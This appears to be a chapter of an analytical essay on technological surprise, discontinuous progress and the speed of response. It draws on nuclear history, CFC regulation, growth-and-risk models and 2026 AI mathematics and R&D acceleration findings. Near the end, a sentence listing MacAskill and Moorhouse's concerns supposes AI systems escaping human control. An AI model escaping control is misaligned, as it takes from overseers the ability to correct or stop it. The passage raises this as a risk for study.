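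In 2001, Australian researchers accidentally made mousepox deadlier, a result that could help someone who wanted to make a virus deadlier on purpose. The National Academies' *Emerging and Converging Technologies* cites their result as evidence that altering a microbe can give it devastating ways to evade the immune system. It also notes that it is hard to plan how to manage a technology's risks when nobody can predict how people might misuse it.

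Each of these surprises requires a different kind of preparation. If the date is uncertain, people can start early. If the size is uncertain, they can leave a wide safety margin. If the use is uncertain, they may have to rely on the general resilience that Wildavsky recommended, because they don't know what to defend against.

### Hidden dangers in a first test

In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the earth's history. He worried that it might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to run the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered more calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test in 1945, the world's first nuclear explosion, confirmed this.

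Bostrom points out that we were lucky that physicists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity. Both groups were calculating what would happen in conditions that had never existed on earth. If the air had been easy to ignite, and the reason had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, the Trinity test would have ended all life on the planet. Castle Bravo shows that very good physicists can leave out something important and be confident in the result, although an error of that size would have mattered in 1945 only if the atmosphere had been fairly close to igniting.

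Bostrom calls this kind of danger a Type-0 vulnerability. It exists if some technology carries a hidden risk that makes the accidental devastation of civilisation the default outcome once people discover the technology. "Accidental" here means strictly that the disaster comes from bad luck and not from a failure to cooperate. Suppose the calculations had given a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and another ten years of study would have settled the question. The scientists would presumably have preferred to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The race would then have been a partial cause of any disaster, so this wouldn't be a clear example of Type-0. In a true Type-0 case, even a perfectly cooperative world would go ahead, because everyone would mistakenly think that the benefits outweighed the risks.

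Bostrom imagines a particle accelerator that starts turning ordinary matter into a form called strange matter and so destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and think the chance is negligible. Bostrom agrees, but he argues that if it did happen, a flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinarily bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the real risk averages one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

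Beyond a certain point, checking a calculation by an independent method is more useful than making it more precise. Physicists have such a check for accelerators, because cosmic rays with even more energy have been hitting the earth and the moon for billions of years without destroying either. No similar natural experiment exists for mirror bacteria.

Bostrom thinks the risk of a Type-0 disaster is usually negligible, and is most likely to be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions. This is a reasonable way to decide which experiments deserve a closer look, though most of them will turn out to be harmless. For example, physicists have cooled small clouds of atoms to temperatures lower than any known in nature without causing a disaster.

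### Why surprise raises risk

People would have some chance of protecting themselves from most dangerous breakthroughs if they had enough time. Suppose the protection, such as a vaccine or a system of international inspections, takes five years to build and work starts today. The table shows the chance that it is ready in time if the breakthrough is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the period.

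| When the breakthrough could arrive | Average wait | Chance that the protection is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 years from now | 10 years | 100% |
| 0 to 20 years from now | 10 years | 75% |
| 2 to 4 years from now | 3 years | 0% |
| 0 to 6 years from now | 3 years | About 17% |

When the average wait for a breakthrough is ten years, more uncertainty about its date raises the chance that the world will be unprepared from zero to 25%. When the average wait is three years, more uncertainty lowers that chance, because the world can be ready only if the breakthrough comes late. An unpredictable date is therefore a risk factor only when people would otherwise have had enough time to prepare.

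In practice, uncertainty about timing may do more harm by delaying the start of work on protection. If protection takes five years to build, a government that knew the breakthrough was ten years away could safely wait five years before starting. One that thinks the breakthrough could come at any time in the next 20 years should start immediately, but it might then pay to maintain the protection for 15 years before anyone needs it. The spending is even harder to justify if the breakthrough might never come. Many governments would rather wait for a clear sign, but if that sign appears two years before the breakthrough, the protection will be three years late.

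Underestimating the size of an effect also does more harm than overestimating it. Planners who keep ships far enough away for an explosion equivalent to 8 million tonnes of TNT waste a little effort if the bomb releases only 4 million, but people are hurt if it releases 15 million.

Surprises sometimes help defenders. The unexpected discovery might be a vaccine, and attackers can't plan to use a weapon that nobody has thought of. But these benefits don't fully balance the dangers, because people can still use a vaccine that arrives late, while an unexpected weapon may do irreversible damage.

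Even if a few specialists see a breakthrough coming, the world gets no time to prepare unless they can persuade the people who would have to act. Szilard saw in 1933 that nuclear weapons might be possible, but a warning didn't reach President Roosevelt until six years later.

### How often progress jumps

A discontinuity is a jump in performance far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how common such jumps have been, to help judge whether AI might make one. It measures them in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose the best machine of five years ago produced 600 units, and output had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that produces 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

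The researchers began with inventions that sounded like sudden advances, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and found historical data for 38 related trends. They calculated the discontinuity at every data point and called it large if it was at least 100 years. They then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to stand out, and called the ones that passed "robust". Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused these jumps.

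| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
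| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The largest jump was also the most dangerous, but most of the others were harmless. Only three of the ten were weapons, and one of those, the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city.

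The size of each jump depends heavily on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had kept doubling in power at the earlier rate, they would have needed more than 5,000 years to reach that power, which is not far from AI Impacts' estimate. If they had instead gained the same fixed amount every century, they would have needed about three million years. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends even more on the choice of trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that the sizes of Royal Navy ships had been following.

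Whether progress appears to jump also depends on what is measured. Grace found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, so a graph of cost might not show a jump. Someone worried about war would care more about the weight of the bombs, because it determines how many aircraft it takes to destroy a city.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain a large jump, so its results don't show that about a third of all technologies make one. It therefore treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds for similar trends. They are loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period.

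On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. But some of the trends go back to the ancient world, and most of the jumps came after 1800. This may be because modern records are better or because progress is faster. If faster progress is the reason, the average understates how often jumps happen today.

An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a jump in progress. Penicillin caused no jump in progress against syphilis, measured by either deaths or cases. The printing press seems to have made book production grow faster from then on, without causing an unusually large jump at the time. A jump may also be a warning of further rapid progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change came at the same time as a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that someone should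 check.

### Surprises in AI

AI progress has surprised most forecasters, even though researchers test new models on the same sets of questions year after year and graph the results. Nobody in 1933 had a similar graph of progress towards a nuclear bomb.

In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of predicting events) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the results AI achieved a 9.7% probability, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters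 had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected about $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 30 to 60. So they weren't simply cautious about all new technology. The four AI questions are not independent tests, because anyone who misjudged chatbots in general would have got all of them wrong. It is more telling that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, although the formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

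Forecasts about unsolved mathematics did worse. Many of them were about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one before AI got involved, which left little evidence to base a forecast on, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. By November 2025, experts had become more optimistic, but not by nearly enough. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median member of a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

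It happened within a year:

- In May 2026, a model from OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry.
- In July, another AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported.
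- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, also reported troubling questions about how the company had done it.
- In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

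Even people who had seen the earlier results didn't expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The one strong hint came on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and found the full proof far more shocking.

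A few people did better. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One good prediction among thousands doesn't prove that Schmidt had special foresight, and a government would have had difficulty knowing in advance that it should believe him. AI's capabilities surprised forecasters much more than its effects did. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right about the economy, since AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

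The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also in October, was a different kind of surprise, because most experts had believed the hypothesis was true. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the aim is to set a group of switches so that they satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule involves three of the switches. Ten switches have about 1,000 combinations, and 100 switches have more than a million trillion trillion. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the puzzle in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of switches, whatever the method.

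On 26 October, OpenAI published a method that is faster than the exponential time hypothesis allows, along with a computer-checked proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech report, explains that the method is still too slow to settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every puzzle whose answers are easy to check can also be solved quickly.

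Three leading researchers on the problem reacted differently in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised. Impagliazzo wished a human had made the discovery and could explain the thinking behind it. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

Anthropic announced within hours that its own model had found almost the same proof. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish report, both companies' models found their proofs on the same day, 16 October. The matching date must be partly a coincidence, but if two companies can make the same discovery at about the same time, it probably depended more on how capable AI models had become than on one brilliant idea. That would make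 it harder to keep a dangerous discovery secret, as Szilard tried to, but easier to forecast one, because forecasters can measure how capable models are.

### Steady averages and sudden abilities

Some measures of AI have improved very smoothly. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either of the AI trends it studied, chess ratings and image-recognition errors. Progress in chess was so regular that Grace calls a program that was four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". Particular abilities can still change suddenly while the average improves steadily, so these findings are compatible with the events of 2026.

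Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and each year AI goes from completely failing another ten of them to doing them perfectly. The average score rises by ten points a year, even though AI learns each task suddenly. A government could use the average to predict that AI would learn ten more tasks next year, but not whether designing a pathogen would be one of them.

There is also reason to expect models to improve suddenly at tasks with many steps. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Two tenfold cuts in the error rate per step therefore take the model from almost certain failure to likely success. Real models can check their work and try again, so their success rates won't match these figures exactly, but long tasks that allow few mistakes should still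 tend to go from nearly impossible to fairly easy over a short period.

The record in mathematics fits this explanation reasonably well. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Anyone following these scores could see that AI was quickly getting better at mathematics. Todd still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard exercises and having new ideas. He underestimated the general trend and also misjudged what it meant for a particular task.

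A single solved problem always looks like a jump, because a problem is either solved or not. The number of problems solved is a fairer measure of progress, and it rose from one fairly famous result in May to hundreds in October. That is extremely fast, but anyone paying attention in the summer had warning.

The historical trends offer some support for this idea. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in the others. Grace expects uneven narrow trends to average out into a smooth broad one, but isn't sure that they do. For example, rockets improved fairly steadily, but the overall altitude record still jumped when they overtook everything else.

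Developers who want to know whether a model is dangerous should test the dangerous abilities directly, because an average score could hide them. Success at one task may also reveal little about performance on others. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Mapping future technologies

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which makes discovery seem largely a matter of chance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković thinks we should identify the dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", in advance and leave them undeveloped. He wants researchers to draw up a "tech tree", a term from computer games for a chart of which inventions lead to which others. They could then mark the dangerous branches before anyone reached them.

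Ćirković compares this to repairing a car. Finding the broken part among tens of thousands seems hopeless to most drivers, but a good mechanic can do it without knowing every part in detail, using a mental map of what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković argues that it must always be possible to map technology in this way, because engineers develop it in steps and can usually justify each step in terms of existing technologies. For technologies further off, he recommends exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build. Researchers could also combine expert surveys, patent analyses and computer models.

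Ćirković himself raises the main objection, which is that a technology nobody has predicted yet is probably only weakly connected to existing knowledge, so a map would be most likely to miss it. He answers that people have often been wrong to declare things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that sceptics have to prove that a map is impossible.

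This answer weakens his argument, because Comte and Wright were trying to predict what future technology could and couldn't do, and a map would have to get that right. The comparison with a mechanic has a similar weakness. Somebody designed the car, and the mechanic has seen many others like it break down, but nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that don't exist yet.

Past cases are a better test, and the results are mixed. The intercontinental missile is a success for mapping. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the time, so Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a jump in speed as soon as rockets had enough range. Mirror life is a more recent success, since biologists described the danger when the ability to create it was probably at least a decade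 away. Teller's question about the atmosphere was also a kind of exploratory engineering. All three cases depended mostly on existing science.

Maps would have done much worse where the science was about to change. Grace notes that people seem not to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale. A map drawn by Rutherford in 1933 would have left them out. For superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, a map could have been misleading. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found that an unexpected material, a ceramic, superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related material did so at more than 90 degrees.

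Computer scientists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to judge which problems had no fast solution. GeekWeek reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had relied on it. Recording that some experts, such as Williams, doubted the hypothesis would have made those judgments more accurate, but less useful for deciding which dangers to ignore.

Mapping therefore seems worth doing for technologies that follow from known science, especially to find out how people could use them. It is much less reliable for predicting dates, and failing to find a dangerous technology is only weak evidence that none is possible. A published map would also show malicious people where to look. This is a bigger problem for a weapon that somebody could make as soon as they had the idea than for something like mirror life, which would still take even the best laboratories years of difficult work.

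## Speed of change and speed of response

A technology can be entirely predictable and still change too fast for people to deal with. Suppose farmers' use of a new pesticide doubles every five years, exactly as its manufacturer forecast, and governments take 20 years to ban it effectively after the first sign of harm. By then, farmers will be using 16 times as much as they were at the first sign of harm. If use doubled every ten years, they would be using only four times as much. Uncertainty about when a technology will arrive makes preparation even harder.

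Governments could also limit the damage by acting sooner. If they took five years instead of 20, even the pesticide whose use was growing faster would only have doubled in use by the time they acted. Fast change is therefore a risk factor mainly when the response is slow by comparison.

### Invention, adoption and response

The speed of change can mean the speed of invention, which is how quickly researchers discover or improve a technology, or the speed of adoption, which is how quickly other people start to use it. The speed of response is how quickly a society notices a danger, works out its cause, agrees what to do and gets people to comply.

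Invention and adoption often happen at very different speeds. The ceramic superconductors of 1987 were a sudden advance, but almost all power lines are still made of ordinary metal. Genetically modified soybeans spread much faster. American farmers first planted them commercially in 1996, and 18 years later they made up 94% of the country's soybean crop.

The speed that matters most depends on the hazard. A refrigerant that damages the atmosphere does little harm until millions of people use it, so slow adoption leaves time to find the problem. If one release of a pathogen could start a pandemic, slow adoption by hospitals and drug companies would offer little protection.

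### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans, are a good example. Many of the dates below come from Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences*.

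| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1930 | A division of General Motors patents CFCs as a safe refrigerant |
| 1934 | Scientists establish that the ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation |
| Late 1930s | Industrial production starts to grow quickly |
| 1971 | Researchers find CFCs in the air everywhere they look |
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
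| 1978 | The United States bans most spray cans that contain CFCs |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Countries agree on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production |
| 1996 | Rich countries end almost all production |

The first warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer came 44 years after they were patented. Governments took another 13 years to agree on a treaty, which at first required them only to halve production. A near-total ban in rich countries came 22 years after the warning. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the ozone hole still forms every year. People adopted a useful product over several decades and nobody understood the harm until its use was widespread, so the problem did not require rapid invention.

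The dilemma does not always hold. Control of CFCs came late but worked, partly because a few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes. People can also sometimes recognize a danger early, as the warning about mirror bacteria showed.

Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change, since nobody can reliably predict their effects. Drug companies have to do something similar. They test a new drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many more, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale, so its use grows only as fast as knowledge of its effects. Andrews points out that social media companies, by contrast, tend to run small trials only to check that a product works technically, and then release it to everyone.

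### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a related worry, called the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than the law governing it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues made it the theme of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011).

Andrews explains several causes of the delay. Someone who sues a company usually needs evidence that it has already caused harm. Legislators rarely act until newspapers and organised campaigners have made an issue hard to ignore. Rules that wait for evidence are less likely to waste money on trivial dangers, but they work poorly when the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe.

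A law can also go out of date before legislators pass it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft with no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators had to work out rules for such models while still negotiating the rest. The Act came into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. Some rules stay relevant longer than others. A speed limit applies even to cars designed after it was set, whereas a rule about carburettors became largely irrelevant once manufacturers stopped fitting them.

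### State risk and step risk

If governments can't respond faster, they could try to slow the technology down. That might make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on where the danger comes from.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear war is an example, because every year with nuclear weapons is another year in which somebody might use them. A step risk comes from passing through a particular transition, however long that takes. Some economists call it a "transition risk". It disappears once the new technology is established (Goff 2025).

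Imagine that the world has a 0.1% chance each year of a war that destroys civilisation. In 50 years, a new technology will end that danger permanently, but its arrival carries a 5% step risk of destroying civilisation in some other way. The chance of getting through both is:

0.95 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95 × 0.951 ≈ 0.904

Now suppose that people could halve the passage to 25 years, but that hurrying would change the step risk to some other value, *s*. The chance of getting through would be:

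(1 − *s*) × 0.999²⁵ ≈ (1 − *s*) × 0.975

The two are equal when the step risk *s* is about 7.3%, so hurrying is better only if *s* stays below that. If rushed engineers skipped enough safety work to raise *s* to 10%, waiting would be better.

Similarly, stretching the passage to 100 years would lower the total risk only if the extra time cut the step risk from 5% to less than about 0.13%, because another 50 years of state risk is almost as dangerous as the whole step.

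These answers depend heavily on the yearly state risk, which nobody knows.

| State risk per year | Hurrying pays if the step risk stays below |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 26% |

Someone who thinks nuclear war is quite likely should accept a much riskier transition than someone who thinks it is very unlikely. The example also favors speed, because it assumes that the new technology removes the state risk completely. If the weapons remained after the transition, an early transition would achieve much less.

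### A model of growth and survival

In the best-known formal argument for speed, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes it more likely that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. They first consider only state risk, where the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per year) depends only on how advanced technology is. If *X* is the sum of the yearly hazard rates from now on, the chance of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ.

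Living with a dangerous technology is like driving below a crumbling cliff. Driving faster means less time under the rocks if the cliff ends somewhere, and if it never ends, a rock will eventually hit the car at any speed. The driver therefore gains nothing by slowing down, and parking under the cliff is the worst choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain, since even a small yearly risk adds up without limit.

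This doesn't show that the cliff ends, so their second model adds a reason to expect that it might:

δ = δ̄ × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

Here δ is the hazard rate, δ̄ is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process. In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. A society that did both would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

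The model assumes that a planner chooses *x* to best balance consumption and safety. In a poor society the planner spends nothing on safety, because people badly need the goods. As people get richer, another television matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution and income. Survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough. Economists measure this decline with γ, which has to be greater than 1 in this model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

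The simulation starts in 1949 and uses a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for today, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in a 2007 review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rate peaks in about 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is modest, but most people would expect speeding up a dangerous process to lower the chance of survival.

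### What the case for acceleration assumes

The result applies when everything accelerates at once, including vaccines, detectors and other safety measures. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* uses the paper to suggest that faster AI may be safer, but the result doesn't cover speeding up a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology gets more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve with time and can't be sped up. In that example, humanity has a chance of surviving if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances too fast. The pesticide ban poses the same problem, because it takes 20 years however quickly farmers adopt the pesticide.

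Assuming a planner is also generous, because real governments may spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. They also say their argument is no reason to oppose regulation, since growth makes the world safer in their model mainly through stricter regulation.

Step risk, the danger that comes from new inventions, also changes the result. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early version of the model, objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the risk should fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. This is only partly right, because existing nuclear weapons would remain. But if most of the danger comes from new inventions, stopping would be safest.

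Trammell and Aschenbrenner deal with this by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If policy stays the same, doubling the speed halves the time each stage takes and has the following effects.

| ζ | Risk per year | Total risk over the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as high | Twice as high |

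If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally risky whether it arrives alone or with others. A higher value is plausible if inventions that arrive together overload the people who check them. Nobody has measured ζ for the technologies that matter most.

With a good planner, faster progress can be safer even at somewhat higher values of ζ, because greater danger prompts more spending on safety. This works best for safety measures that cover many dangers. For example, one system that tests sewage for new diseases can monitor for accidents at any number of laboratories, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The effect also requires that society has already begun to make sacrifices for safety, which doesn't happen until about 2049 in the main simulation.

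In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". The new version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that this rate can have an upper limit if risk increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This conclusion is more useful than "faster is safer" because it allows for growth that is too slow or too fast, though a government can't tell from it which problem it has.

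### Measuring the pace of AI

People currently worry most about the speed of AI, and the most detailed measurement of it comes from inside one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

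The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved on this index before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
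| The same scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build the models, did not cause the acceleration. Its researchers guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in the research, mostly to assist human researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

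The estimate could be too high, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. The result surprised some specialists. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

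Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap" to others.

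That fear is reasonable, because a published explanation could speed up the whole industry. But without one, governments have to rely on METR's judgement about something that affects how soon they need to act. Collingridge thought people lacked knowledge early on because nobody had it, whereas here some people have it but can't share it.

Another measure is the length of task that AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, estimates that this length doubles about every 3.5 months for recent models. If that continued for the 40 months that the AI Act took, the length would grow more than 2,500-fold. The tasks are all in coding, where developers have concentrated their efforts, so other abilities may be improving more slowly.

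Deciding to slow down is also hard for a single company, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in September 2026, while METR's researchers were at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow the pace so that safety measures could catch up.

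### A century of change in a decade

Faster AI research could speed up other fields. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon do so much research that a century of technological progress happens in a decade. At ten times the speed, the six years between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima would have been about seven months, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have been 31 hours. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds during those 13 days, and they couldn't have thought ten times faster to make up for the lost time.

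MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about many challenges arriving close together. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, AI systems that escape human control, disputes over who owns resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. Any one of these could occupy governments for years.

Governments can fall behind when the same number of challenges arrives in less time. Suppose a century brings 50 challenges and governments can deal with one a year. If the challenges are spread evenly over the 100 years, one arrives every two years and governments keep up. If they are compressed into ten years, five arrive each year, and 40 are still waiting at the end of the decade. Even if AI advisers made governments twice as fast, 30 would still be waiting.

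MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is sensible to leave some of the hardest problems until more capable AI can solve them, but they recommend preparing for others now. For example, a new weapon might arrive before the AI that could defend against it, and the first country to claim the resources of space might be impossible to dislodge.

The argument for rapid technological change depends on research speeding up across many fields, and more thinking won't necessarily achieve that. A ten-year drug trial takes ten years however clever the scientists are. Delays like this are common in medicine and construction but rare in mathematics and software, which may be why the latter two have changed so quickly.

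### The case that adoption will be slow

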